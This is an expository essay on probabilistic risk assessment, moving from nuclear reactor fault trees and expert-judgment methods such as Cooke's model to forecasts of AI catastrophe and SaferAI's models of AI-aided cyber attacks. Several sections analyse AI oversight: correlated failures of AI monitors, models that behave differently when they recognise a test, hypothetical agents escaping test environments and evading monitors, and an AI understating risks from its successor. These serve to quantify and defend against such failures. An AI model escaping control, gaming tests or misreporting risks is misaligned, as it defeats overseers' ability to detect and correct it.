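Five large power reactors have melted down worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl (1986) and three at Fukushima (2011). At the predicted rate, there was an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The chance of five or more meltdowns was only 0.4% if they were independent, but they were not, because one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima.

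The observed rate is therefore three to five times the estimate, which is within or at the edge of the range that Lewis and colleagues thought too narrow. The estimate did better than the reviews of the 1970s would suggest, but the comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team had not studied, and because reactors changed, partly in response to Three Mile Island. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that the rate of nuclear incidents and accidents had fallen since the 1970s, so an average over the whole period probably understates the early risk and overstates the recent risk.

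*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that calculations of this kind are biased low because they cannot account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for and flooded the generators meant to power the cooling. Analysts can include such a wave in an event tree and mark the generators as failed, but only if they consider a wave that high.

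### Scoring near misses

Lewis and colleagues also urged the NRC to analyse precursors, the smaller events that could have led to a serious accident. The NRC set up a programme to do this, which still runs. For each event, analysts take the plant's event and fault trees and set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1. They keep the usual failure probabilities for everything else, then recalculate the probability of core damage.

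Suppose the pipe in the earlier example breaks and one pump fails, but the other prevents core damage. If pump failures are independent, the second pump had a 1% chance of failing, so the event scores about 0.01. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the score is about 0.11, because the first failure makes the second much more likely. The NRC classifies an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. The Browns Ferry fire scored about 0.2.

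Adding up the scores also gives a rough meltdown rate. If the precursors from 1,000 reactor-years have scores totaling 0.3, the implied rate is about one meltdown per 3,300 reactor-years. This method uses far more evidence than a count of meltdowns, although an error in the trees affects every score.

A precursor can also warn of a specific accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. NRC analysts later scored the event at about 0.07. The company that had designed both reactors did not clearly warn the other plants at the time.

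### What nuclear insurers knew

Insurers had their own estimates of nuclear risk, which Trout and colleagues consider very accurate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the rate of core damage insurers seemed to expect, one instance per 400 reactor-years.

That study is probably Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*. Wood used a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, had presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover between $40 million and $95 million. About 58% of the premium was available for claims, so they would break even if the annual chance of a claim was 580 in a million, or about one in 1,700.

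For an accident with claims of $25 million, the amount paid after Three Mile Island, the premiums implied a rate of one in 1,060 reactor-years, while WASH-1400 implied one in 33,000. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years, so Wood concluded that the insurers' estimate was much closer.

A single accident is weak evidence that the insurers' implied rate was accurate. At that rate, the United States should have had about five accidents this costly by now. It has had one, though reactors have become safer.

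The premiums may not have been estimates of risk. The general manager of the insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. A minimum charge would explain why the price stopped falling at $40 million, even though larger accidents were presumably less likely. Wood also had to assume that insurers made no excess profit and did not charge extra for taking risk.

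The insurers were growing more confident just before the accident. Deitchman and King (1976), in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance*, reported that the industry's safety record had led to much lower rates and large premium refunds. The premiums also reflected claims from people outside the plant rather than core damage, and a core can melt without causing many claims. Because cover stopped at $95 million, we can infer almost nothing from the premiums about what insurers expected from a catastrophe.

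### From reactor parts to AI pathways

Some AI risk modellers, including the research group SaferAI, point to WASH-1400 as a flawed first attempt that was worth making. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the reactor method into a procedure and a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

Assessors first search for hazards by working through a taxonomy of the AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and of the parts of society it could affect. This is meant to stop them from assessing only the dangers that people already talk about.

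For each hazard, the assessors trace pathways from the system to the harm, both forwards and backwards. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws. Working forwards, they might trace a path from a flaw to an attack on a power company, a blackout and deaths in hospitals. Working backwards from the blackout, they might notice another path, in which there is no attacker and the company's own AI agent gives the grid a bad instruction.

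Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results into a report card. Wide bands reflect the assessors' uncertainty better than exact figures do, but that uncertainty grows with each step in a pathway. If a pathway has three steps, each with a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of completing it is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

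The extremes are unlikely if the errors at each step are independent. If each true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall within a range of about 45-fold rather than 1,000-fold. But an assessor who underestimates a model's abilities at one step will probably underestimate them at every step. Bands can also hide real changes, because a safeguard that cuts a risk by two-thirds may leave it in the same band.

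### What replaces a pump's failure rate

Fault trees work for a power grid because engineers can divide it into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide up this way. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail, so they compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. Their framework uses test results, evidence from similar systems and expert judgment instead of component failure rates.

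Reactor analysts used judgment too. Lewis and colleagues defended this for individual steps when the experts were familiar with that kind of event, but worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's main steel vessel. Many steps in an AI pathway resemble the vessel failure because experts have little or no experience of them.

Safeguards around an AI model are better suited to fault trees because developers can test them separately. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. If they are built on the same underlying model and half their misses have a shared cause, about one in 200 does.

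AI developers can run both monitors on 10,000 staged actions and count how many both miss. They should expect about one if the failures are independent and about 50 if half are shared. Reactor engineers could not afford to test emergency pumps together that many times under accident conditions.

The results apply only to the kinds of action the testers staged. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it. Developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model or the monitors.

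### Whether a list of failures can be complete

Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody could prove they had considered every accident. But they could narrow the search, because a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, and fuel melts only when it produces more heat than the cooling removes. Any accident missing from their list would also have to overheat the fuel in this way to cause a large release.

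Lewis and colleagues agreed that a complete list of accidents was impossible and said analysts should try to show that the missing ones added little risk. In the three years after the study, nobody found a new accident sequence that doubled the total risk. But the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

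AI has no single bottleneck of this kind, because a model can contribute to harm through the code it writes, the advice it gives or the decisions it makes. A taxonomy helps assessors consider more possible sources of harm, but it can't guarantee that they have considered them all. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks.

Narrower scenarios can have a step that every route must pass through. A model cannot run on an outsider's computers unless those computers receive a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer that limits how much data can leave the computers holding the weights makes every route harder, including routes that nobody has listed. The limit doesn't help against a model that causes harm from the developer's own computers.

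Incident records can also show how incomplete a list is. Suppose a developer has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a 12 in 200 chance, or 6%, that the next incident will be of a new kind. It assumes that the system and its uses stay the same, and it does not measure how harmful the new kinds would be.

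### Precursors for AI

Analysts could score an AI near miss much as they score a reactor's. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment and a network filter fails to block it, but an engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down. In drills, engineers miss such traffic 20% of the time, and an automatic cut-off, the last safeguard, fails 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, the agent had a 1% chance of getting past both the engineer and the cut-off, but the chance could be as high as 5% if both depend on the same incomplete logs.

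That score is the chance that the agent keeps running, not that a catastrophe occurs. The NRC's scores give only the chance of core damage, which does not always harm the public. AI analysts could similarly choose an intermediate event, such as an agent running for a day outside its developer's control. They could then compare incidents and developers without estimating what such an agent would do next.

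Scoring requires detailed reports of which safeguards failed and which worked. American reactor operators must report many equipment failures even when no harm results. For AI, Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. An anonymous report could omit which model was involved, but other developers would need enough detail to check their own systems for the same fault. The operators at Three Mile Island did not get such detail about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

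Analysts would also need to know how many near misses go unnoticed. A failed pump usually shows up on an instrument or at the next inspection, while an agent that evades its monitors may leave no obvious trace. Developers could estimate how many escapes go undetected by staging some. If monitors detect 40 out of 50 staged escapes, the true number of escapes is probably about a quarter higher than the recorded number, as long as real escapes are no harder to detect than staged ones.

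## Structured expert judgment on ice sheets and on AI

Reactor analysts relied on judgment wherever they had no failure rates. Climate scientists have the same problem with the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which satellites have tracked for only about 25 years. Computer models still poorly represent the processes that could make the ice collapse quickly. In 2018 researchers asked 22 specialists how much the ice would raise sea level by 2100 and beyond, and gave the most weight to those who did best on test questions. Forecasters have also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, but usually without weighting the answers this way.

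### Questions with and without answers

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two workshops, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated future snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, assuming either 2°C or 5°C of warming by 2100.

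The experts answered each question with their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 90 cm thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10 cm, an even chance that it is below 30 cm, and a 5% chance that it is above 90 cm. They discussed the questions together but answered alone, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

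Nobody will know the right answers until 2100, so the organisers added 16 seed questions whose answers they could check. One seed question for an earlier ice-sheet panel was how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost, on average, in 2009–10. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the same method, experts should be able to give ranges that contain the true value about as often as they claim, though they are not expected to know such figures.

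### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who co-wrote the ice-sheet paper, developed the scoring method in the 1980s. He treated each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test against the seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) gives the formulas.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pₖ and the actual shares sₖ. With N seed questions, the mismatch is:

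T = 2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that each of the expert's bands takes up, the information score, I, is the average over all seed questions of:

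Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

The expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at or above a cut-off, and zero otherwise.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. On one of them, expert A gives 20, 60 and 100, and expert B gives 80, 100 and 120. If the true value lies between 20 and 120, the extended interval runs from 10 to 130. A's four bands take up 10, 40, 40 and 30 of its 120 units, for an information score of 0.16. B's take up 70, 20, 20 and 10, for a score of 0.75. If the information scores average the same over all ten questions, the results could be:

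| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert B with two fewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch, T | 0.89 | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.0018 | 0.10 |
| Information score, I | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C × I | 0.14 | 0.0013 | 0.075 |

With a cut-off of 0.01, expert B gets no weight, so the panel's forecast is the same as expert A's. But if two more true values had fallen inside B's ranges, B would have received 36% of the weight.

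An expert's weight usually depends far more on calibration than on information. In the ice-sheet study, calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and information scores by only a factor of three. But small differences between good calibration scores mean little, because a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 1. An expert who scores 0.8 gets twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.4, although luck could easily explain the difference.

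The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6.

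### What the ice-sheet panel concluded

Bamber's team dropped one expert from each workshop for misinterpreting the questions. Of the other 20, eight had calibration scores above the cut-off of 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from London. Their weighted forecasts for 2100, with other causes of sea-level rise added in the last two columns, were:

| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets, median | Rise from ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total rise, median | Total rise, 95th percentile |
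|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

The top of the experts' range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise under high emissions was 94 cm. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had given a comparable likely range of 6 to 35 cm. The experts' uncertainty had also grown since a similar panel in 2012, because glaciologists had proposed new ways for the ice to collapse. Research can reduce a lack of knowledge in the long run, but it can first reveal that people knew less than they thought.

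According to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*, the IPCC's later report includes a high-impact projection with an 83rd percentile of 1.61 metres, close to the panel's 1.74 metres. The IPCC used the panel's results to produce that projection, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The organisers also asked the experts how the processes depended on one another. For example, they asked how likely runoff was to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if the flow of ice from Greenland did. The chance would be 5% if the two were independent, but a very warm century could increase both. Including the experts' answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

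The choice of weights can matter more than that. In an earlier trial for 3°C of warming, nine equally weighted experts gave an average rise of 61.5 cm from the ice sheets by 2100. Weighting the experts by performance, which kept only two of the nine, cut this to 33.5 cm. In the 2018 study, the cut-off that maximised the combined forecast's score would also have left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a lower cut-off so that both workshops were represented, which made the ranges somewhat wider.

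### Whether the weights improve forecasts

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this test is circular and that it measures success by the product of scores that Cooke's method is designed to raise.

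Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Of two larger reanalyses by other researchers, the first favoured performance weights, but the second, with 40 studies, found no significant difference.

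Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. The experts did equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, and the new combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test always shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing toss.

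Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer ones. They did better because they gave narrower ranges, though their average calibration score on the test questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54. A planner who mainly fears the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

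These tests still use Cooke's own measures. A simpler measure is how close the combined median is to the true value. Cooke (2008) reported no significant difference between equal and performance weights on this measure, but a later analysis of 75 million test predictions found that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of them. Most of the improvement in point forecasts seems to come from asking experts for ranges at all. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. The last comparison overstates the advantage of performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them.

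The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. Cooke's team randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled scores in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by luck. About three-quarters of the 530 experts scored badly enough for a standard test to reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

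The better experts are hard to identify from a few questions. When the researchers recalculated the ice-sheet weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and his co-authors concluded that such tests support the general method but cannot validate a particular set of weights.

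Calleo also warns that seed questions often depend on one another. If all ten questions concern the same unusual year, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of them because of one surprise. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

A simple correction divides T by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If the ten questions in the example above counted as only five effective questions, expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, which is above the cut-off, and B would receive 22% of the weight instead of none.

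### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures rely more on discussion than on scores. In the Delphi method, which some terrorism modellers used, experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, usually over several rounds. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises the method for pushing experts to agree. If half a panel starts at 1%, the other half starts at 20%, and everyone settles on 8%, the final answer hides the initial split, which is more important for the organisers to know than the 8%.

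The IDEA protocol includes discussion but does not seek consensus. Its name stands for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". Experts first make private estimates, then compare them, clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically, using either equal or performance weights. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note continuing disagreement about which weighting is better. The seismologists' panels at Yucca Mountain combined discussion with equal weights and used no seed questions.

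Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the IDEA protocol on one step of a cyberattack, the creation of malware. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success without AI, then asked how much it would help the group to have a model that could solve a given test problem. The experts had 15 minutes for each of five problems.

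The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems. Only seven people stayed to the end. Individual answers differed widely, and the organisers discarded those of two experts who had misread the question. The workshop had no seed questions, so nobody could tell whether the experts who expected a large effect were better judges than those who expected a small one.

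### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest attempt to settle a disagreement about AI catastrophe through discussion, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers recruited 80 experts on AI and other global risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on politics and economics.

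Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Because nobody could score forecasts for 2100, the organisers offered rewards for accuracy on short-term questions, for predicting what other participants would say, and for writing persuasive arguments. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
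|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument barely changed either group's views. The experts may have worried too much because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. The superforecasters may have worried too little because they were used to questions on which forecasts of dramatic change are usually wrong.

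The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term forecasts in 2025. The experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI test results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. The experts had given an AI system an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The participants had overestimated progress in hydrogen fuel and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

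### Newer panels and the revisions of 2026

The institute then held a smaller, more intensive discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing some severe and lasting harm to humanity within the next 1,000 years at about 30%, compared with the worried group's 40%.

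Surveys reach many more people but have other weaknesses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was 5% among those asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second event is narrower than the first, so it can't be more likely. If a change of wording can double the answer, the median is a poor basis for an exceedance curve. Cooke's team warns against treating surveys of this kind as structured expert judgment.

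Averages of such answers may be even less reliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' point forecasts are so heavy-tailed that the average may not settle on a stable value as more forecasts are added.

Two forecasting groups brought forward their dates for advanced AI in late 2026. All the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported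 in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

One large revision does not prove that the earlier forecasts were careless, since good forecasters should change their minds when they see surprising evidence. But well-calibrated forecasters should not keep revising in the same direction, because they could then have predicted the next revision and already included it in their forecast. The two groups also follow much of the same news and research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent revisions would be.

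These revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, so their effect on the risk depends on the period. Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If the chance that it arrives by 2030 rises from 40% to 80%, the risk by 2030 doubles from 4% to 8%. The risk by 2100 hardly changes if the forecaster always expected superhuman AI well before then. The tournament's sceptics expected slow progress, so faster arrival would give them a reason to raise their longer-term estimate too.

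### From seed questions to catastrophe

Cooke's method assumes that people who judge their uncertainty well on seed questions will also do so on the questions that matter. This is plausible for ice sheets, since both kinds of question concern snow, melting and moving ice. But even there, the seed questions concern recent or present-day ice, whereas the panel was asked about ice under conditions no one has observed.

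The gap is wider for AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants with more accurate short-term forecasts did not clearly differ from everyone else in their views of the long-term risk, so weighting them by accuracy would have done little to settle the dispute.

Questions on which the groups differed could shift the balance between them a little. Giving the two groups equal weight, as rival branches of a logic tree, produces an average extinction risk of 1.7%. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so Bayes' theorem raises the experts' weight to 79% and the average to 2.4%. But this step assumes that being right about mathematics tests is evidence of being right about extinction. The Olympiad result shows that AI advanced faster than most people expected, but not whether people will be able to control more advanced systems or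 defend themselves against those who misuse them.

Questions about AI progress are also highly dependent on one another. If capabilities improve faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate scores on mathematics, programming and cybersecurity tests all at once. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions is correlated in this way by at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

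Better seed questions would ask about the later steps towards a catastrophe, and about outcomes with different causes. Organisers could ask how many of 100 staged intrusions a company's defenders will stop within an hour, how long developers will take to fix the next serious flaw in an AI agent, or how many people will fall for a simulated fraud. The answers would be available within months. An expert who did well would have shown some judgment about defences as well as about AI models.

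Seed questions would still test only moderate surprises. Cooke's scores measure whether true values fall outside an expert's 90% range about one time in ten, while the disagreement in the tournament was between one chance in 33 and one in 263. An expert can be reliable about one-in-ten surprises and still be wrong by a factor of ten about such rare ones. Touzet and colleagues name calibrated expert judgment as a priority for further research on AI risk models, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates among the field's problems.

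### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer many forecasting questions about as well as skilled people. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI system had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but a year before that it was about 20 points.

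Human experts can spend only a day or two on a panel, so organisers rarely ask them more than 20 seed questions. An AI system can answer thousands, which would allow much more precise scores and some test of its forecasts for rare events. Organisers can also ask it the same question in several wordings to see how much its answer depends on the phrasing.

The organisers would have to use questions whose answers became known after the system's training ended. Otherwise the system might recall the answers, and a high score would not be evidence of good judgment. Live contests such as those on Metaculus avoid this problem, but their questions take weeks or months to resolve, and developers may have replaced the system by then.

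*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) combines AI models using a method related to Cooke's. It scores each model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer on seed questions, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel answered 87.8% of difficult multiple-choice exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for an equally weighted panel. The best single model did about as well as the weighted panel, at 88.0%, but made confident mistakes nearly twice as often.

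The seed questions in that experiment came from the same exams as the test questions, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting a new kind of event. The models may also share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. If the errors of ten equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent forecasts. If a panel of AI systems all gave a 1% chance of catastrophe, their agreement would therefore be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

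Developers may soon ask AI systems to estimate the risks of the next generation of models, or may already be doing so. A system could score well on seed questions by answering them honestly and still understate the danger from its successor. A human expert who works for the developer could do the same, but the organisers can at least recruit experts who work elsewhere.

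## Nine models of AI-aided cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research group, has used both human experts and an AI system to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyber attacks. In December 2025 it published models of nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model breaks an attack into steps, much as WASH-1400 did with reactor accidents, and produces an estimate of the yearly loss in dollars. SaferAI warned against basing decisions on the exact figures, but it published enough of its working for others to see how it reached them.

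### Four numbers multiplied together

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from each kind of attack as a product:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm. The yearly damage is $100 million. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the damage rises to $400 million, so the uplift is $300 million a year. We can also use the formula to divide the increase between its sources, and on a logarithmic scale each doubling accounts for half.

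*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for estimating the numbers in a risk model. Modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They then use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to split the chance of success into stages. An attacker has to get through every stage, so an attack with ten stages that each work 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time.

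The third step is to estimate the damage without AI. One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and threaten to publish copies unless it pays. SaferAI used police, industry and news reports to estimate that ten criminal groups each make 200 such attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success. That comes to $102 million of harm a year.

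The last three steps bring in AI. Modellers pick risk indicators, ask experts what these imply for each number in the formula, and combine the answers in a simulation.

### From a test score to a loss

A risk indicator is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. SaferAI looked at more than 20 tests of AI hacking ability and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks aren't ranked by difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI system rank them and a human expert check part of the list.

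Both tests are a poor match for some of the numbers in the formula. SaferAI linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays a ransom, because its code-breaking puzzles give some indication of how well an AI system could lock files. Several experts found it hard to infer negotiating skill from those puzzles.

SaferAI also had to interpret the benchmark score. The best AI system on the BountyBench leaderboard had found five of the 47 flaws, those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI added up those ranks to get 113, then counted how many flaws, starting from the easiest, had ranks adding up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113. SaferAI therefore treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, although it had found only two of those 14. Under the same rule, a system that found only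 the hardest flaw would count as able to find the nine easiest. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the two-round IDEA procedure but worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The experts saw five tasks from each test. For each task, they imagined that attackers had an AI system able to solve it and every easier one, then estimated the effect on a number in the formula. They made 50 estimates per round, five for each of ten numbers, and gave a range and a confidence level with each. SaferAI says the exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

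The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task. Experts whose answers were far from the group's did not always give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident. Without seed questions, SaferAI could not tell which experts were right, and it gave them all equal weight.

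For all nine scenarios, SaferAI also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The simulation turns each answer into a probability distribution. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every number in the formula from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. SaferAI repeated this 100,000 times to get a range of possible yearly losses. Drawing all the values from one expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the range reflects the disagreement between experts.

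### What the models estimated

The estimates below come from the AI system and compare yearly damage without AI to yearly damage with the best AI of late 2025:

| Kind of attack | Attacker | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Largest rise of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Rise, with more attacks but no better chance of success |
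| Stealing and selling access to networks | One to three criminals | Rise |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | About ten professionals | Rise |
| Ransomware against small companies | About ten professionals | Rise |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten professionals | Fall, despite a better chance of success |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level hackers | Rise |
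| Sabotage of a large power company | State-level hackers | Rise |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Fall |

The estimates were even higher for a future AI system that could solve every task in the two tests. No single number in the formula accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios. More attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the estimators thought that attacking more often would attract the police.

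The seven rises are less informative than they look, because SaferAI left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The two falls are also doubtful. The estimators argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the decline came from how the AI system stated its uncertainty.

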